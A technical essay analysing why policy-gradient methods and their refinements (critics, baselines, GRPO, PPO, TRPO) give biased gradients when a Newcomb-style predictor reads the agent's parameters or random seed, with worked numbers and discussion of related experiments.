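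A more careful predictor might run several copies and fill the box if most of them one-box. With three copies, the chance of a majority is 3p² − 2p³, which is closer to 0 or 1 than p is. The expected return becomes 10(3p² − 2p³) + 5(1 − p), whose slope in p is 60p(1 − p) − 5. This is positive only when p lies between about 0.09 and 0.91. Outside that range, a small increase in p hardly changes the chance of a majority, so it adds less to the expected return than it loses from the transparent box.

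| How the predictor decides | Range of p in which more one-boxing raises the return | Highest return |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | all p | 10, as p approaches 1 |
| Majority of 3 copies | 0.09 to 0.91 | 10.2, at p = 0.91 |
| Majority of 101 copies | 0.38 to 0.62 | 11.8, at p = 0.62 |
| Exact p, threshold at one half | none | approaches 12.5, just above p = 0.5 |

As the predictor gets better at telling which action the policy favours, the best policy two-boxes more often. If an agent one-boxes 62% of the time, a majority vote of 101 copies nearly always comes out for one-boxing, and the agent also collects the 5 from the transparent box in 38% of episodes. The range in which the full gradient points towards one-boxing also shrinks. With 101 copies, a learner that one-boxes with probability p = 0.3 earns about 3.5, and the full gradient lowers p, away from the much higher returns above p =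 0.5.

The mean of the score-function estimator is −5p(1 − p) in every row, because two-boxing yields 5 more than one-boxing regardless of how the predictor fills the box.

### A threshold at one half

In the last row of the table, the predictor reads p exactly and fills the box only if p exceeds 0.5. The expected return is 10 + 5(1 − p) above the threshold and 5(1 − p) at or below it. Both expressions fall at a rate of 5 as p rises, so the estimator is unbiased everywhere except at the threshold, but the learner still loses most of the available reward.

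Suppose the agent starts at θ = 2 and again adds the exact mean of the estimator after each round. Its p goes 0.88, 0.81, 0.67, 0.40, 0.17, and its return goes 10.6, 10.9, 11.6, 3.0, 4.2. The first two updates raise the return because the predictor still fills the opaque box and the agent takes the contents of the transparent box more often. The third update moves p below the threshold and lowers the return by almost nine points. After that, p keeps falling, because below the threshold the return rises as p falls, towards a limit of 5. Smaller steps would delay the drop in return but not prevent it, and following the full gradient would make no difference.

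Bell and colleagues note that when the environment changes discontinuously with the policy, there may be no optimal policy, and this predictor gives an example. At p = 0.5, the box is empty and the return is 2.5. For any p above 0.5, a slightly smaller p that is still above 0.5 gives a higher return. The return can get arbitrarily close to 12.5 but never reaches it.

An agent that one-boxes 51% of the time and collects nearly 12.5 is exploiting the predictor. Nozick ruled this out in a note to his original paper by having the predictor leave the opaque box empty if it expects the chooser to randomise. Under this rule, one-boxing with certainty would earn 10, but no finite θ makes p equal to 1 in the one-parameter policy. Every policy the learner can reach therefore randomises, so the opaque box is always empty and the return is 5(1 − p). The learner that drifts towards two-boxing is then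 doing the best it can.

### A predictor with out-of-date parameters

Now suppose that the predictor fills the box with probability p again, but works from a copy of θ saved before the latest update. If pₖ is the probability of one-boxing in round k, the expected return in that round is

5 − 5pₖ + 10pₖ₋₁.

When the learner sets pₖ, the chance that the box is full in round k no longer depends on pₖ. The gradient of that round's return is therefore −5p(1 − p), and the estimator is unbiased.

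The learner's p goes 0.50, 0.22, 0.11, 0.07, as in the first table, because the estimator's mean does not depend on how often the box is full. If the predictor also starts from p = 0.50, the returns are now 7.5, 8.9, 6.7, 5.7. From the second round on, they equal the forecasts in that table. The first update raises the return for one round, while the predictor is still using the old policy. Once the predictor responds to the update, the return falls below its starting level.

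The learner loses in the end because its objective leaves out later rounds. Each pₖ lowers the return by 5pₖ in its own round and raises it by 10pₖ in the next. If a reward in the next round is worth δ times as much as one now, more one-boxing is worthwhile whenever 10δ > 5, or δ > 1/2. A learner that maximizes the return of each round separately in effect sets δ to zero. The estimator is not biased, since it correctly measures the slope of this single-round objective.

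In practice, the two faults can be hard to tell apart. With a step size of 0.01 instead of 1, the first update lowers p by only 0.003, and the agent gains about 0.016 in the following round before the predictor catches up. The return would seem to fall almost from the start, as it does when the predictor is up to date. If the predictor instead copied θ only once, before training, the box would be full half the time whatever the agent learned, and two-boxing, which earns 10, would be the right policy.

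The published experiment closest to the running example has a delay of this kind. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020), an agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous action. Cooperating earns 0 after cooperation and −1 after defection, while defecting earns 0.5 after cooperation and −0.5 after defection. Multiplying these rewards by ten and adding ten gives the payoffs of the running example, with cooperation as one-boxing and the previous action as the forecast. The policy has a single parameter, passed through the same S-shaped function, and the learner is REINFORCE with a discount factor of zero, so it counts only the current step's reward.

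The basic learners almost always learned to defect, which is equivalent to two-boxing. Krueger and colleagues considered this the desired result. They were concerned about systems such as news recommenders, which could improve their scores by changing their users' interests, and wanted to know when a learner meant to optimize only immediate reward would start to invest in future reward.

How to classify the predictor depends on when the learner updates. If it updates after every step, the previous action came from older parameters, and the learner is short-sighted but unbiased. If it keeps θ fixed for many steps, the previous action was sampled from the current policy, and the same updates are a biased estimate of how the long-run average reward changes with θ.

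Krueger and colleagues also restored cooperation in two ways. First, they added a second REINFORCE loop that adjusted the parameters to maximize total reward over the last T steps, and cooperation appeared only when T was greater than 1. Second, they used population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst with copies of the best. This often produced cooperation too, even when it compared learners on a single step. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a learner which is cooperating now was probably cooperating one step earlier, so selection favours it. When they moved learners between copies of the environment, so that the benefit of cooperating went to whichever learner arrived next, cooperation fell almost to its original level.

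A longer horizon can help in this game because the next reward depends on an action that the learner has recorded. If the predictor instead read saved parameters, counting the next round's return would not be enough. That return would depend on the saved θ, and the action the agent drew would affect it only slightly, through the update. The estimator's mean would stay at about −5p(1 − p), while the slope of the two-round objective is +5p(1 − p), so the estimator would again be biased even though the learner was no longer short-sighted.

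## Why critics, baselines and trust regions do not help

Practitioners usually modify the basic score-function estimator by replacing the return with a learned estimate, subtracting a baseline from it or limiting the size of each update. These changes make learning faster and steadier, but their derivations also assume that the environment does not respond to θ.

### The line of the proof that drops the terms

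Sutton and colleagues prove the policy gradient theorem recursively. Let V(s) be the expected return from state s, and Q(s, a) the expected return after taking action a there. V(s) is the average of Q(s, a) over the policy's actions, so the product rule gives

∇V(s) = Σ [ ∇π_θ(a | s) Q(s, a) + π_θ(a | s) ∇Q(s, a) ].

The proof then writes Q(s, a) as the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′), and differentiates it:

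∇Q(s, a) = γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) ∇V(s′).

On this line the gradients of R and T disappear. In a Markov decision process they are zero, and the paper passes over the step without comment. If the environment responds to θ, the line should be

∇Q(s, a) = ∇R_θ(s, a) + γ Σ V(s′) ∇T_θ(s′ | s, a) + γ Σ T_θ(s′ | s, a) ∇V(s′).

The last term contains ∇V at the next state, so we finish the proof by substituting the same formula there, then at the state after that, and so on. Each substitution leaves the terms without ∇V. In the published proof, the only such term is Σ ∇π_θ(a | s) Q(s, a), and summing it over all the states the agent visits gives the classical theorem. With the full line, each state also contributes a reward term and a transition term.

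In the running example, a single substitution is enough. The proof keeps −5p(1 − p) and drops 10p(1 − p).

### A critic with perfect values

An actor-critic method trains a second function, the critic, to estimate V or Q, and uses its estimates in place of some or all of the observed return. This removes much of the noise from chance in individual episodes.

Suppose p = 0.8 and the critic has learned the exact values of the two actions, 8 for one-boxing and 13 for two-boxing. The learner can then compute Σ ∇π_θ(a) Q(a) exactly, without sampling actions, but the result is 0.16 × (8 − 13) = −0.8, while the full gradient is +0.8.

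Both of the critic's values are correct, but the learner also needs their slopes. Each value rises by 1.6 per unit of θ, which cannot be determined from the numbers 8 and 13. If the policy moves to p = 0.6, the critic will replace them with 6 and 11, which are also correct. A standard critic does not take θ as an input and keeps no record of the old values, so the learner cannot detect that the change in policy made both actions worse.

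Sutton and colleagues also proved that an imperfect critic gives the exact gradient if it is the linear function of the policy's score that best fits the action values. For the one-parameter policy, this critic has a single weight w and assigns w(1 − p) to one-boxing and −wp to two-boxing. The best fit is w = −5 at every p, which gives −5(1 − p) and 5p. These are the advantages of the two actions, meaning their values minus the policy's average return. The 10 in the opaque box does not affect w.

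The paper explains that such a critic has to get the relative value of the actions right in each state, "not the absolute value, nor the variation from state to state". In a Markov decision process, this simplifies what the critic has to learn and has no downside. In Newcomb's problem, the whole benefit of one-boxing comes from the absolute values, which rise by 10 for both actions as p goes from 0 to 1.

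### Baselines and group comparisons

A baseline b(s) is a number that the learner subtracts from the return before multiplying by the score. It may depend on the state s but not on the action. Because the average score in each state is zero, the baseline's average contribution is also zero. Subtracting it therefore leaves the estimator's mean unchanged and cannot correct any bias.

A baseline does reduce the variance. At p = 0.8, the estimate from a single episode has a standard deviation of about 5.1. Subtracting the average return of 9 reduces this to 2.0, so the learner needs less than a sixth as many episodes to estimate the wrong slope with the same precision.

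A baseline that lags behind the policy does not help either. Suppose p has just fallen from 0.8 to 0.6 and the baseline is still 9. The average payout is now 8, so episodes fall short of the baseline by 1 on average, which is evidence that the last update did harm. But the learner multiplies this average shortfall by the score, whose mean is zero, so the shortfall contributes nothing to the estimator's mean. That mean is 0.24 × (6 − 11) = −1.2, as it would be with any other baseline.

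Group-relative methods, such as GRPO (group relative policy optimization), apply the same idea to training language models. The model generates several answers to one prompt, a scoring rule grades them, and the learner subtracts the group's mean grade from each grade. Training then makes answers above the mean more likely and answers below it less likely. These methods need no separate critic.

Suppose the prompt poses Newcomb's problem, and the predictor reads the model's parameters and decides once, for the whole group, whether to fill the box. Four of the group's five answers one-box. If the box is full, the payouts are 10, 10, 10, 10 and 15, with a mean of 11. If it is empty, they are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 5, with a mean of 1. Subtracting the mean gives each one-boxing answer −1 and the two-boxing answer +4 in both cases, so the results don't depend on whether the box was full. Many versions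 also divide by the group's standard deviation, here 2, which rescales these numbers but keeps their signs.

If the predictor filled a separate box for each answer, the comparison would be noisier, but two-boxing would still score 5 more on average, because all the answers come from the same θ and the predictor gives each of them the same chance of a full box. The comparison could show the benefit of being disposed to one-box only if the group included answers from models with different parameters.

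### Trust regions

Large updates can ruin a policy even in an ordinary environment, because the data come from the old policy and may be a poor guide to a very different one. Trust-region methods keep the new policy close to the old one. Their justification goes back to *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (2002), in which Kakade and Langford sought an algorithm guaranteed to improve a known measure of performance with every update.

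Their starting point was the performance difference lemma. In the form that the lecture note *Performance Difference Lemma* uses, it is equivalent to

J(new) − J(old) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ A_old(sₜ, aₜ) ],

where the average is over episodes played by the new policy and A_old is the advantage under the old one. To prove it, one adds and subtracts the old value V_old(sₜ) at every step of such an episode. The return then becomes V_old(s₀) plus a discounted sum of the terms

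rₜ + γV_old(sₜ₊₁) − V_old(sₜ).

The average of this expression, given the state and action, is A_old(sₜ, aₜ), but only if the rewards and transitions are the same under the new policy as they were under the old one.

The learner cannot evaluate the right-hand side before it has run the new policy. It therefore uses a surrogate, which averages the advantages of the new policy's actions over the states that the old policy visited. Kakade and Langford worked out how much this substitution can cost. In their scheme, the new policy follows some alternative policy π′ with probability α at each step and the old policy otherwise. With values scaled by 1 − γ, they proved that

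J(new) − J(old) ≥ α/(1 − γ) · [ Ā − 2αγε / (1 − γ(1 − α)) ].

Here Ā is the average advantage of π′'s actions in the states that the old policy visits, and ε is the largest absolute value of π′'s average advantage in any state. For small α, the gain is proportional to α and the penalty to α², so a small enough step must improve the policy if Ā is positive.

In the running example, let p = 0.8 and let π′ be the policy that always two-boxes. Its advantage Ā is 5p = 4. There is only one decision, so we can set γ to 0, which removes the penalty. With α = 0.25, p falls to 0.6 and the theorem guarantees a gain of at least 1, but the return falls from 9 to 8. The paper's more cautious step-size rule gives α = 1/15 and a guaranteed gain of 0.13, but the return falls by 0.27. The return falls in both cases because its slope in p is +5, while the surrogate's is −5.

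Basu and colleagues derive a version of the lemma for environments that depend on the policy:

J(new) − J(old) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ { A_old(sₜ, aₜ) + (R_new − R_old)(sₜ, aₜ) + γ Σ (T_new − T_old)(s′ | sₜ, aₜ) V_new(s′) } ].

The average is now over episodes in which the new policy acts in the old environment, and V_new is the value of the new policy in the environment it brings about. The first extra term is the change in rewards and the second is the change in transitions. The course notes *Approximate Planning* give three versions of such a lemma, the most general of which covers different policies in different decision processes. The course uses that version because a learner may plan with an inaccurate model estimated from data. With a parameter-reading predictor, the environment itself changes when the policy does.

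For the move from 0.8 to 0.6, the advantages contribute +1. The change in rewards contributes 10 × (0.6 − 0.8) = −2, because the box is full less often whichever action the agent takes. Together they give the correct total, −1.

Smaller steps do not solve the problem, because both contributions shrink in the same proportion. The error that Kakade and Langford bounded is second-order, since it comes from a small change in the policy combined with a small change in the states it visits. The environment's response to the policy is first-order. Basu and colleagues assume that rewards and transitions change by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the policy, so their bound on the two extra terms shrinks only in proportion to that change. A trust region would therefore guarantee improvement only where the environment responded weakly enough. In the running example, the predictor's response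 is worth 10 per unit of p, and it would have to be worth less than 5.

The two best-known methods based on this argument are TRPO (trust region policy optimization) and PPO (proximal policy optimization). TRPO maximizes the surrogate subject to a limit on how much the action probabilities can change. PPO clips the surrogate so that it stops increasing once an action's probability has changed in the favoured direction by more than a set fraction, often 20%.

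Clipping slows the decline in return but does not reverse it. With exact advantages and a clip of 20%, PPO could lower p from 0.8 to 0.64, 0.51 and 0.41 over three rounds, and the return would fall from 9 to 8.2, 7.6 and 7.0.

Both methods reuse episodes from the old policy by weighting each action by the ratio of its new probability to its old one. In Newcomb's problem, an exact correction would also need a ratio for the contents of the box. This second ratio is p_new/p_old when the box is full and (1 − p_new)/(1 − p_old) when it is empty. The learner can compute the first ratio from its own network, but the second depends on how the predictor works.

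### When the agent sees the prediction

In the examples so far, the value of an action changes with θ. The bias can also occur when every action value is constant. Suppose the opaque box is replaced with a glass one, so the agent sees whether it is full before choosing. The predictor fills the box with probability p, where p is now the agent's probability of one-boxing when it sees a full box. Let r be the agent's probability of one-boxing when it sees an empty box.

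There are now two possible start states. With a full box, one-boxing pays 10 and two-boxing 15. With an empty box, they pay 0 and 5. None of these numbers depends on θ, so a critic that has learned them once never needs to change them. The line in the proof by Sutton and colleagues that drops the gradients of R and T is also correct here. The error comes at the end of the proof, which identifies J with the value of one fixed start state. With a start state that depends on the policy, the expected return is

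J = p · (15 − 5p) + (1 − p) · (5 − 5r).

At p = r = 0.8, a full box is worth 11 to the agent and an empty one is worth 1. Raising p lowers the agent's payoff by 5 per unit in the 80% of episodes where the box is full, which gives a slope of −4. The estimator measures only this effect. Raising p also makes the agent more likely to start with a full box, which adds 11 − 1 = 10 to the slope, so the true slope is +6.

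The estimator is correct for r because the predictor does not read r. When the box is empty, two-boxing gains 5 and does not affect the forecast. The learner will therefore learn to two-box whether the box is empty or full, which is correct only when it is empty.

These refinements fail for the same reason. A baseline that depends on the state subtracts 11 when the box is full and 1 when it is empty, which removes the difference between the two cases. A group-relative method compares answers to the same prompt, so if the prompt reveals the forecast, it never compares a full box with an empty one. Similarly, a trading program whose owner inspects its code before deciding how much capital to give it could learn to make the most of the capital it had, but not that a more cautious program would have received more.

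Basu and colleagues keep the distribution of start states fixed, but their formula can cover this case if we add a dummy first state with only one action. The predictor's choice then becomes the first transition, and the missing part of the gradient becomes a transition term.

### Tests of standard learners

In the Tempting Button experiment by Alexander and colleagues, A2C, which has a critic, and PPO, which has a critic and a clipped surrogate, both pushed the button most of the time. In rooms with a button, the reward for each action does not depend on the policy, so the critic's values there can be correct throughout training. As the agent learns to push, rooms without a button become worse, and an accurate critic lowers its estimate for them. That estimate is the baseline in those rooms, so its decline gives the agent no reason to stop pushing.

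The other two programs were Q-learning, which keeps a table of action values, and DQN, which estimates the values with a neural network. They averaged −0.449 and −0.467, which correspond to pushing about 95% and 97% of the time. Neither uses a score-function estimator, so the experiment supports the broader conclusion that learners which compare actions at the current policy do badly when the environment responds to the policy. It does not isolate the effect of the omitted term, because Alexander and colleagues did not run a policy-gradient program with the term restored.

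Alexander and colleagues' other main tests bear less directly on the bias. They combined CartPole, a standard task in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, with two environments that simulate the agent. At each step, the agent had to choose a second action as well as a push on the cart. They compare this to playing with several joysticks that differ only in colour, with a penalty for using the wrong one. In the first environment, the right second action was the one the agent would have chosen if all its past rewards had been zero. In the second, it was the one a copy with half the agent's learning rate would have chosen. They ran DQN and PPO for 10,000 episodes in each environment, with ten random seeds.

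They also tested a modification called the reality check. A modified agent examines its history and, if it finds an action it would not have taken, repeats one fixed action from then on. In real episodes it never finds one, so it behaves normally. But the simulated copy receives a false history, and once it starts repeating its action, the environment rewards one fixed action. The modification significantly improved the performance of both programs in both environments.

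This improvement came from making the simulated copy predictable, not from correcting the gradient. The reality check would not help in Tempting Button, because the simulation there changes only the latest observation. Every action in the history is one the agent really took, so the copy would not freeze.

The CartPole environments also differ from Tempting Button in what they read. *Pseudo-visibility* (Alexander and Pedersen, 2022) distinguishes environments that query the agent's current policy, as a Newcomblike decision process does, from those that depend on how the agent would act after different training. Tempting Button is the first kind. In the CartPole tests, the environment trains its own copy of the agent on an altered history or with an altered learning rate, and never reads the agent's current θ. If we count the copy as a hidden part of the state, the rewards depend on that state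 and the agent's action, much as in an ordinary task. However, Alexander and colleagues modified the programs so that identically trained copies would act identically, which can make the agent and its copy share random numbers.

Alexander and Pedersen propose a different modification for characters in computer games. The game penalizes a character for reacting to a player it should ignore, which it detects by comparing the character's action with what the character would have done if the player had been invisible. The modified learner simulates that alternative itself and adds the resulting action to its observation. They argue informally, without running tests, that an ordinary learner could then learn to avoid the penalty by repeating that action. In Newcomb's problem, adding the forecast to the observation would give the agent the same information as a glass box, but the estimator would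 still omit the effect of θ on the forecast.

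## Predictors that read the sampled action or share the random seed

When a predictor reads the policy parameters θ, the contents of the box are independent of the sampled action given θ, so one-boxing doesn't earn more on average in the agent's records. Most philosophical versions of Newcomb's problem assume that the prediction tends to match the actual choice. In that case one-boxing does earn more on average in the agent's records, and the score-function estimator can have the correct sign.

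### A forecast that depends on the action

Keep the payoffs of the running example, but let the predictor always forecast the drawn action correctly. An agent that one-boxes now always finds a full box and gets 10, and an agent that two-boxes always finds an empty one and gets 5. The expected return is

J = 10p + 5(1 − p) = 5 + 5p,

exactly as with the parameter-reading predictor. But the payoff for each action no longer varies with p, so the omitted term is zero, and the mean of the estimator is the full gradient:

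p(1 − p) · (10 − 5) = 5p(1 − p).

With a step size of 1, the learner's p goes from 0.50 to 0.78, 0.89 and 0.93. With the parameter-reading predictor, it went to 0.22, 0.11 and 0.07. The two environments give every policy the same expected return but train opposite behaviour.

At p = 0.5, the individual payouts are 0, 5, 10 and 15 equally often for an agent facing the parameter-reading predictor, but only 5 and 10 for an agent facing the action-reading one. The estimator depends on how payouts vary with actions at a single θ, which differs between the two environments.

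An imperfect predictor that reads the sampled action forecasts it correctly with probability c, whichever action it is. The average reward is then 10c for one-boxing and 5 + 10(1 − c) = 15 − 10c for two-boxing. The estimator's mean is (20c − 15)p(1 − p), which is again the full gradient, so the learner comes to follow the better policy, which is one-boxing when c exceeds 0.75 and two-boxing when c is lower.

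The parameter-reading predictor that Aryal and colleagues simulated also has an accuracy, α. With these payoffs, the expected return depends on α exactly as it does on c here. The table gives each slope as a multiple of p(1 − p).

| Accuracy (α or c) | True slope, either predictor | Estimator, parameter-reading | Estimator, action-reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −5 | −5 | −5 |
| 0.70 | −1 | −5 | −1 |
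| 0.75 | 0 | −5 | 0 |
| 0.90 | +3 | −5 | +3 |
| 1.00 | +5 | −5 | +5 |

A single formula covers both columns. Let d be the probability that the box is full given one-boxing, minus the probability that it is full given two-boxing. The estimator's mean is always

(10d − 5) · p(1 − p).

For a predictor that reads the parameters, d is 0, and for one that reads the action with accuracy c, d is 2c − 1. The learner moves towards one-boxing when d exceeds b/M, where b is the amount in the transparent box and M the amount in the opaque one. With the payoffs used here, b/M is one half. The formula also covers predictors that are better at recognising one kind of choice than the other. If a predictor is right about 95% of one-boxing choices but only 60% of two-boxing choices, it wrongly predicts one-boxing for the other 40% of two-boxing choices, so d is 0.95 − 0.40 = 0.55 and the learner will one-box.

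Bell and colleagues say in a footnote that this version of the problem can be modelled as an ordinary Markov decision process. The predictor fills the box before the agent acts, but the learner records only actions and payouts. Those would have the same distribution if someone filled the box afterwards, with probability c or 1 − c depending on the action. Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, likewise argue that the problem does not change if the "prediction" comes after the choice.

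Wolpert and Benford mainly argue that the two traditional answers to Newcomb's problem belong to two different games. In one game, the predictor sets the probability of each forecast given the choice, and the agent sets only the probability of each choice. The agent should then one-box if the predictor is accurate enough. In the other game, the predictor alone sets the probability of each forecast, and the agent's choice is independent of the forecast, so the agent should two-box. They prove that the two descriptions conflict for almost any level of accuracy, unless the agent always makes the same choice.

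An action-reading predictor fits the rules of the one-boxing game, but a parameter-reading predictor fits neither that game nor the two-boxing game. Its forecast and the agent's choice are independent draws, as in the two-boxing game, but the agent's policy sets the probability of the forecast, which the rules of that game do not allow. *When to take one box, when to take two* objects that independence would leave the predictor with no skill, and that skill is the defining feature of the problem. This objection does not apply to a parameter-reading predictor, because its skill comes from recognising the policy. At p = 0.9, its forecast matches the choice 82% of the time, even though the two draws are independent.

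A good record over many agents therefore does not show which kind of predictor an agent is facing. In an example from the same paper, half the participants one-box with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2. The predictor always identifies a participant's group correctly and forecasts that group's likelier action. It is right about 80% of the one-boxing choices and 80% of the two-boxing choices, as an action-reading predictor with c = 0.8 would be. With the payoffs of the running example, one-boxing averages 8 and two-boxing averages 7 in the pooled records.

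But participants in the first group always find a full box, so they get 10 for one-boxing and 15 for two-boxing. Participants in the second group always find an empty box, so they get 0 for one-boxing and 5 for two-boxing. Two-boxing yields 5 more in both groups. One-boxing looks better in the pooled records only because most one-boxing choices come from the group with full boxes. A score-function learner uses its own episodes, so it would learn to two-box despite the predictor's record.

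### Repair robots

Meyer, Feldmaier and Shen (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles*, trained simulated agents on a version of Newcomb's problem. In their scenario, two oil wells on the sea floor start leaking at the same time, and two maintenance robots that cannot communicate must each decide whether to repair one. A robot that repairs a well loses 2,000 if its partner also repairs one and 4,000 if its partner does not. A robot that does not repair a well loses 1,000 if its partner repairs one and 3,000 if neither does.

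This is a prisoner's dilemma, which they recast as Newcomb's problem by replacing the partner's decision with a forecast. If we add 4,000 to each payoff and divide the result by 200, repairing yields 10 or 0 and staying away yields 15 or 5. These are the payoffs of the running example, with repairing as one-boxing.

Meyer and colleagues simulated an action-reading predictor with a fixed accuracy, which they varied between experiments. They compared three agents. One used SARSA, a standard value-based algorithm, another kept a running average of the payoff from each action, and the third calculated the expected payoffs directly. The learners usually took the action with the higher estimate and occasionally a random one. Each run lasted 10,000 steps, and the published curves are averages over 50 runs.

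The SARSA agent stayed away when the accuracy was low and repaired when it was high. At accuracies near 0.75 it chose almost at random, because the two actions have about the same expected payoff there. The agent that averaged payoffs came even closer to the calculated solution. Meyer and colleagues conclude that unmodified reinforcement learning finds the action with the highest expected utility.

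They did not test a policy-gradient method, but the score-function estimator compares the same two averages, so it has the same threshold. The result also agrees with a short proof in Oesterheld's *Doing what has worked well in the past* (2018) that repeating whatever has preceded high rewards leads to the choices of evidential decision theory.

The conclusion does not extend to every predictor, and the paper's own motivation suggests an exception. Meyer and colleagues introduce Newcomb-like problems as situations in which others know something about an agent's decision process, for example from a statistical model. A partner that knew only the process, and not the result of a particular random draw, would be reading the policy. If a value-based learner settled on a policy with such a partner, the theorem by Bell and colleagues implies that the policy would be to stay away, even though each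 robot would be better off if both repaired.

### Sharing the random numbers

A predictor needs access to whatever makes a randomising agent's action random to forecast that action perfectly. Such access is hard to arrange when the agent is a person. *When to take one box, when to take two* describes a hypothetical predictor that simulates a participant's thoughts and surroundings, including the coins the participant flips. It also describes a participant who decides to one-box if the digits of their phone number add up to an even number. The participant has never added them up, so the outcome is effectively random to them, but a sufficiently detailed simulation might predict it.

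Most software makes random choices with a pseudorandom number generator, whose internal state determines its output. The agent one-boxes if the generator's next number u, between 0 and 1, is less than p, the probability of one-boxing set by the policy parameters θ. A predictor that has both θ and the generator's internal state can calculate p and u and so reproduce the action. A predictor that has only θ can calculate how likely each action is, but not which one will occur.

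*Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) makes the same distinction for a player who can simulate an opponent's robot before a game. In mixed-strategy simulation, the player learns the robot's action probabilities, and in pure-strategy simulation, the player learns the action it will draw. Against a robot that plays rock, paper and scissors with equal probability, the player can win every time by knowing the draw but gains nothing from knowing only the probabilities.

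Their main example is a trust game. Bob's robot asks Alice to lend it money. If she refuses, both get 0. If she lends and the robot cooperates, each gets 20, but if it defects, Alice loses 100 and Bob gains 100. Alice can expect to gain from lending only if the robot cooperates more than 83.3% of the time. In the paper, she decides whether to pay to simulate the robot. Suppose instead that she always simulates it for free, and that the robot is a score-function learner that starts by cooperating 90% of the time.

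If Alice sees the sampled action, she lends exactly when the robot is about to cooperate. The robot gets 20 for cooperating and 0 for defecting, so it learns to cooperate, and its average return rises from 18 towards 20. If she sees only the probabilities, she always lends at first, and the robot gets 20 for cooperating and 100 for defecting. It learns to defect more often, and its average return rises from 28 to about 33. Once its cooperation rate falls below 83.3%, Alice stops lending. The robot then gets 0 for either action, so the gradient estimate is zero and it stops learning.

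For language models, the random numbers select tokens, the short pieces of text that make up the output. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, explain that the output is a sample from a distribution when the random number generator's state is unspecified. The output becomes deterministic once that state, the model's weights, its input, the sampling procedure and the numerical environment are all fixed. A predictor therefore needs much more than the seed. If the agent reads a web page that has changed since the predictor ran its copy of the agent, the token probabilities change, and the same random numbers can select different tokens. One different token can lead to a different search or tool call, after which the two runs may have little in common.

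Exact reproduction is possible under controlled conditions. *EigenAI* (2026) reports that two machines with the same type of graphics processor ran a language model with fixed seeds on 1,000 prompts, and every result matched to the last bit over 10,000 runs. The model's raw scores differed by about one part in ten million between two different types of processor. In the one-parameter policy, an error of that size in θ would change the action only if u fell between the two values of p, which would happen in fewer than one in ten million episodes. Such errors have many more chances to change a long answer, since each token requires a new draw.

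Some methods for auditing AI services already depend on access to the random seed. *DiFR* (2025) describes two checks on whether a provider is running a language model correctly. One examines the tokens and requires the checker and the provider to synchronise their seeds. The other examines the model's internal activations and works even when the provider cannot reveal its seeds. A predictor with the same access as an auditor could use the seed before the model answers, rather than afterwards as the auditor does.

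Outsiders will seldom be able to read an agent's sampled action or share its random seed. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) argues that artificial agents can almost always randomise independently in practice, since predicting their draws would require exact knowledge of the machine's state and of any random input, such as a video stream or a hardware generator. This supports Bell and colleagues' view that parameter-reading predictors are the more realistic kind for AI. Their reasoning applies best to an outsider who has obtained the program, because a company that runs both the agent and a copy that predicts it on its own computers can give them the same seed.

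### A seed that the predictor shares some of the time

Suppose the predictor runs a copy of the current policy in every episode. With probability λ the copy uses the agent's own random number u, and otherwise it uses a fresh one. The copy one-boxes with probability p in either case, so the box is full with probability p and the expected return is still 5 + 5p.

If the agent one-boxes, the box is certain to be full when the copy used the same number, and full with probability p when it did not. If the agent two-boxes, the box can be full only when the copy used a fresh number. Therefore

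P(full | one-box) = λ + (1 − λ)p,

P(full | two-box) = (1 − λ)p.

The difference d is λ, so the estimator's mean is (10λ − 5)p(1 − p). The omitted term comes from the fresh numbers. When p rises, each action's average payoff rises at a rate of 10(1 − λ), so the term is 10(1 − λ)p(1 − p). The mean and the omitted term add up to 5p(1 − p) for every λ.

The table shows what the learner records at p = 0.8, where the average return is 9 and the full gradient is 0.8 in every row.

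| λ | Forecast matches action | Average for one-boxing | Average for two-boxing | Estimator's mean | Omitted term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68% | 8.0 | 13.0 | −0.8 | 1.6 |
| 0.25 | 76% | 8.5 | 11.0 | −0.4 | 1.2 |
| 0.50 | 84% | 9.0 | 9.0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 0.75 | 92% | 9.5 | 7.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 100% | 10.0 | 5.0 | 0.8 | 0 |

The learner moves towards one-boxing when λ exceeds one half. At exactly one half, the estimator's mean is zero at every p, and the policy changes only through sampling noise, although more one-boxing would always raise the return. Just above one half, the learner moves towards one-boxing very slowly. At λ = 0.6, the estimated slope is a fifth of the true one.

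The predictor's accuracy is a poor guide to which action the agent learns to favour. At λ = 0.25 and p = 0.8, the predictor is right 76% of the time, which is above the threshold for an action-reading predictor, but the agent moves towards two-boxing. Many of the correct forecasts occur only because the agent and its copy both usually one-box. These matches would occur at the same rate if the predictor never saw the agent's random numbers, and they do not make a full box more likely after one-boxing than after two-boxing.

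With the traditional payoffs of $1,000,000 and $1,000, the threshold for λ is 0.001, so the estimator's mean has the correct sign if the predictor shares the seed in more than one episode in a thousand. Learning can still be slow. At p = 0.5 and λ = 0.01, the mean is 2,250, but a single estimate has a standard deviation of about 354,000. The learner would need to average about 25,000 episodes to bring the typical error down to the size of the mean. Without a shared seed, the mean has the wrong sign, and the learner would need about two million episodes to reach the same relative error.

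### A shared seed with old parameters

The bias can also run the other way. Suppose that the predictor has the agent's u but works from a saved copy of the parameters, which gives a one-boxing probability of p′. It fills the box if u is less than p′, and the agent one-boxes if u is less than p. The box is full with probability p′, so the expected return is

J = 5(1 − p) + 10p′.

As with the earlier predictor that used out-of-date parameters, changing p does not affect the current box, and the full gradient of the current return is −5p(1 − p).

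Take p′ = 0.5 and p = 0.6. The value of u then determines everything that happens in an episode.

| Value of u | Agent | Box | Payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | One-boxes | Full | 10 |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | One-boxes | Empty | 0 |
| Above 0.6 | Two-boxes | Empty | 5 |

The agent one-boxes in 60% of episodes and finds a full box in five-sixths of these, so its average reward from one-boxing is 8.3. Two-boxing always yields 5. The estimator's mean is 0.24 × (8.3 − 5) = +0.8, but the full gradient is 0.24 × (−5) = −1.2.

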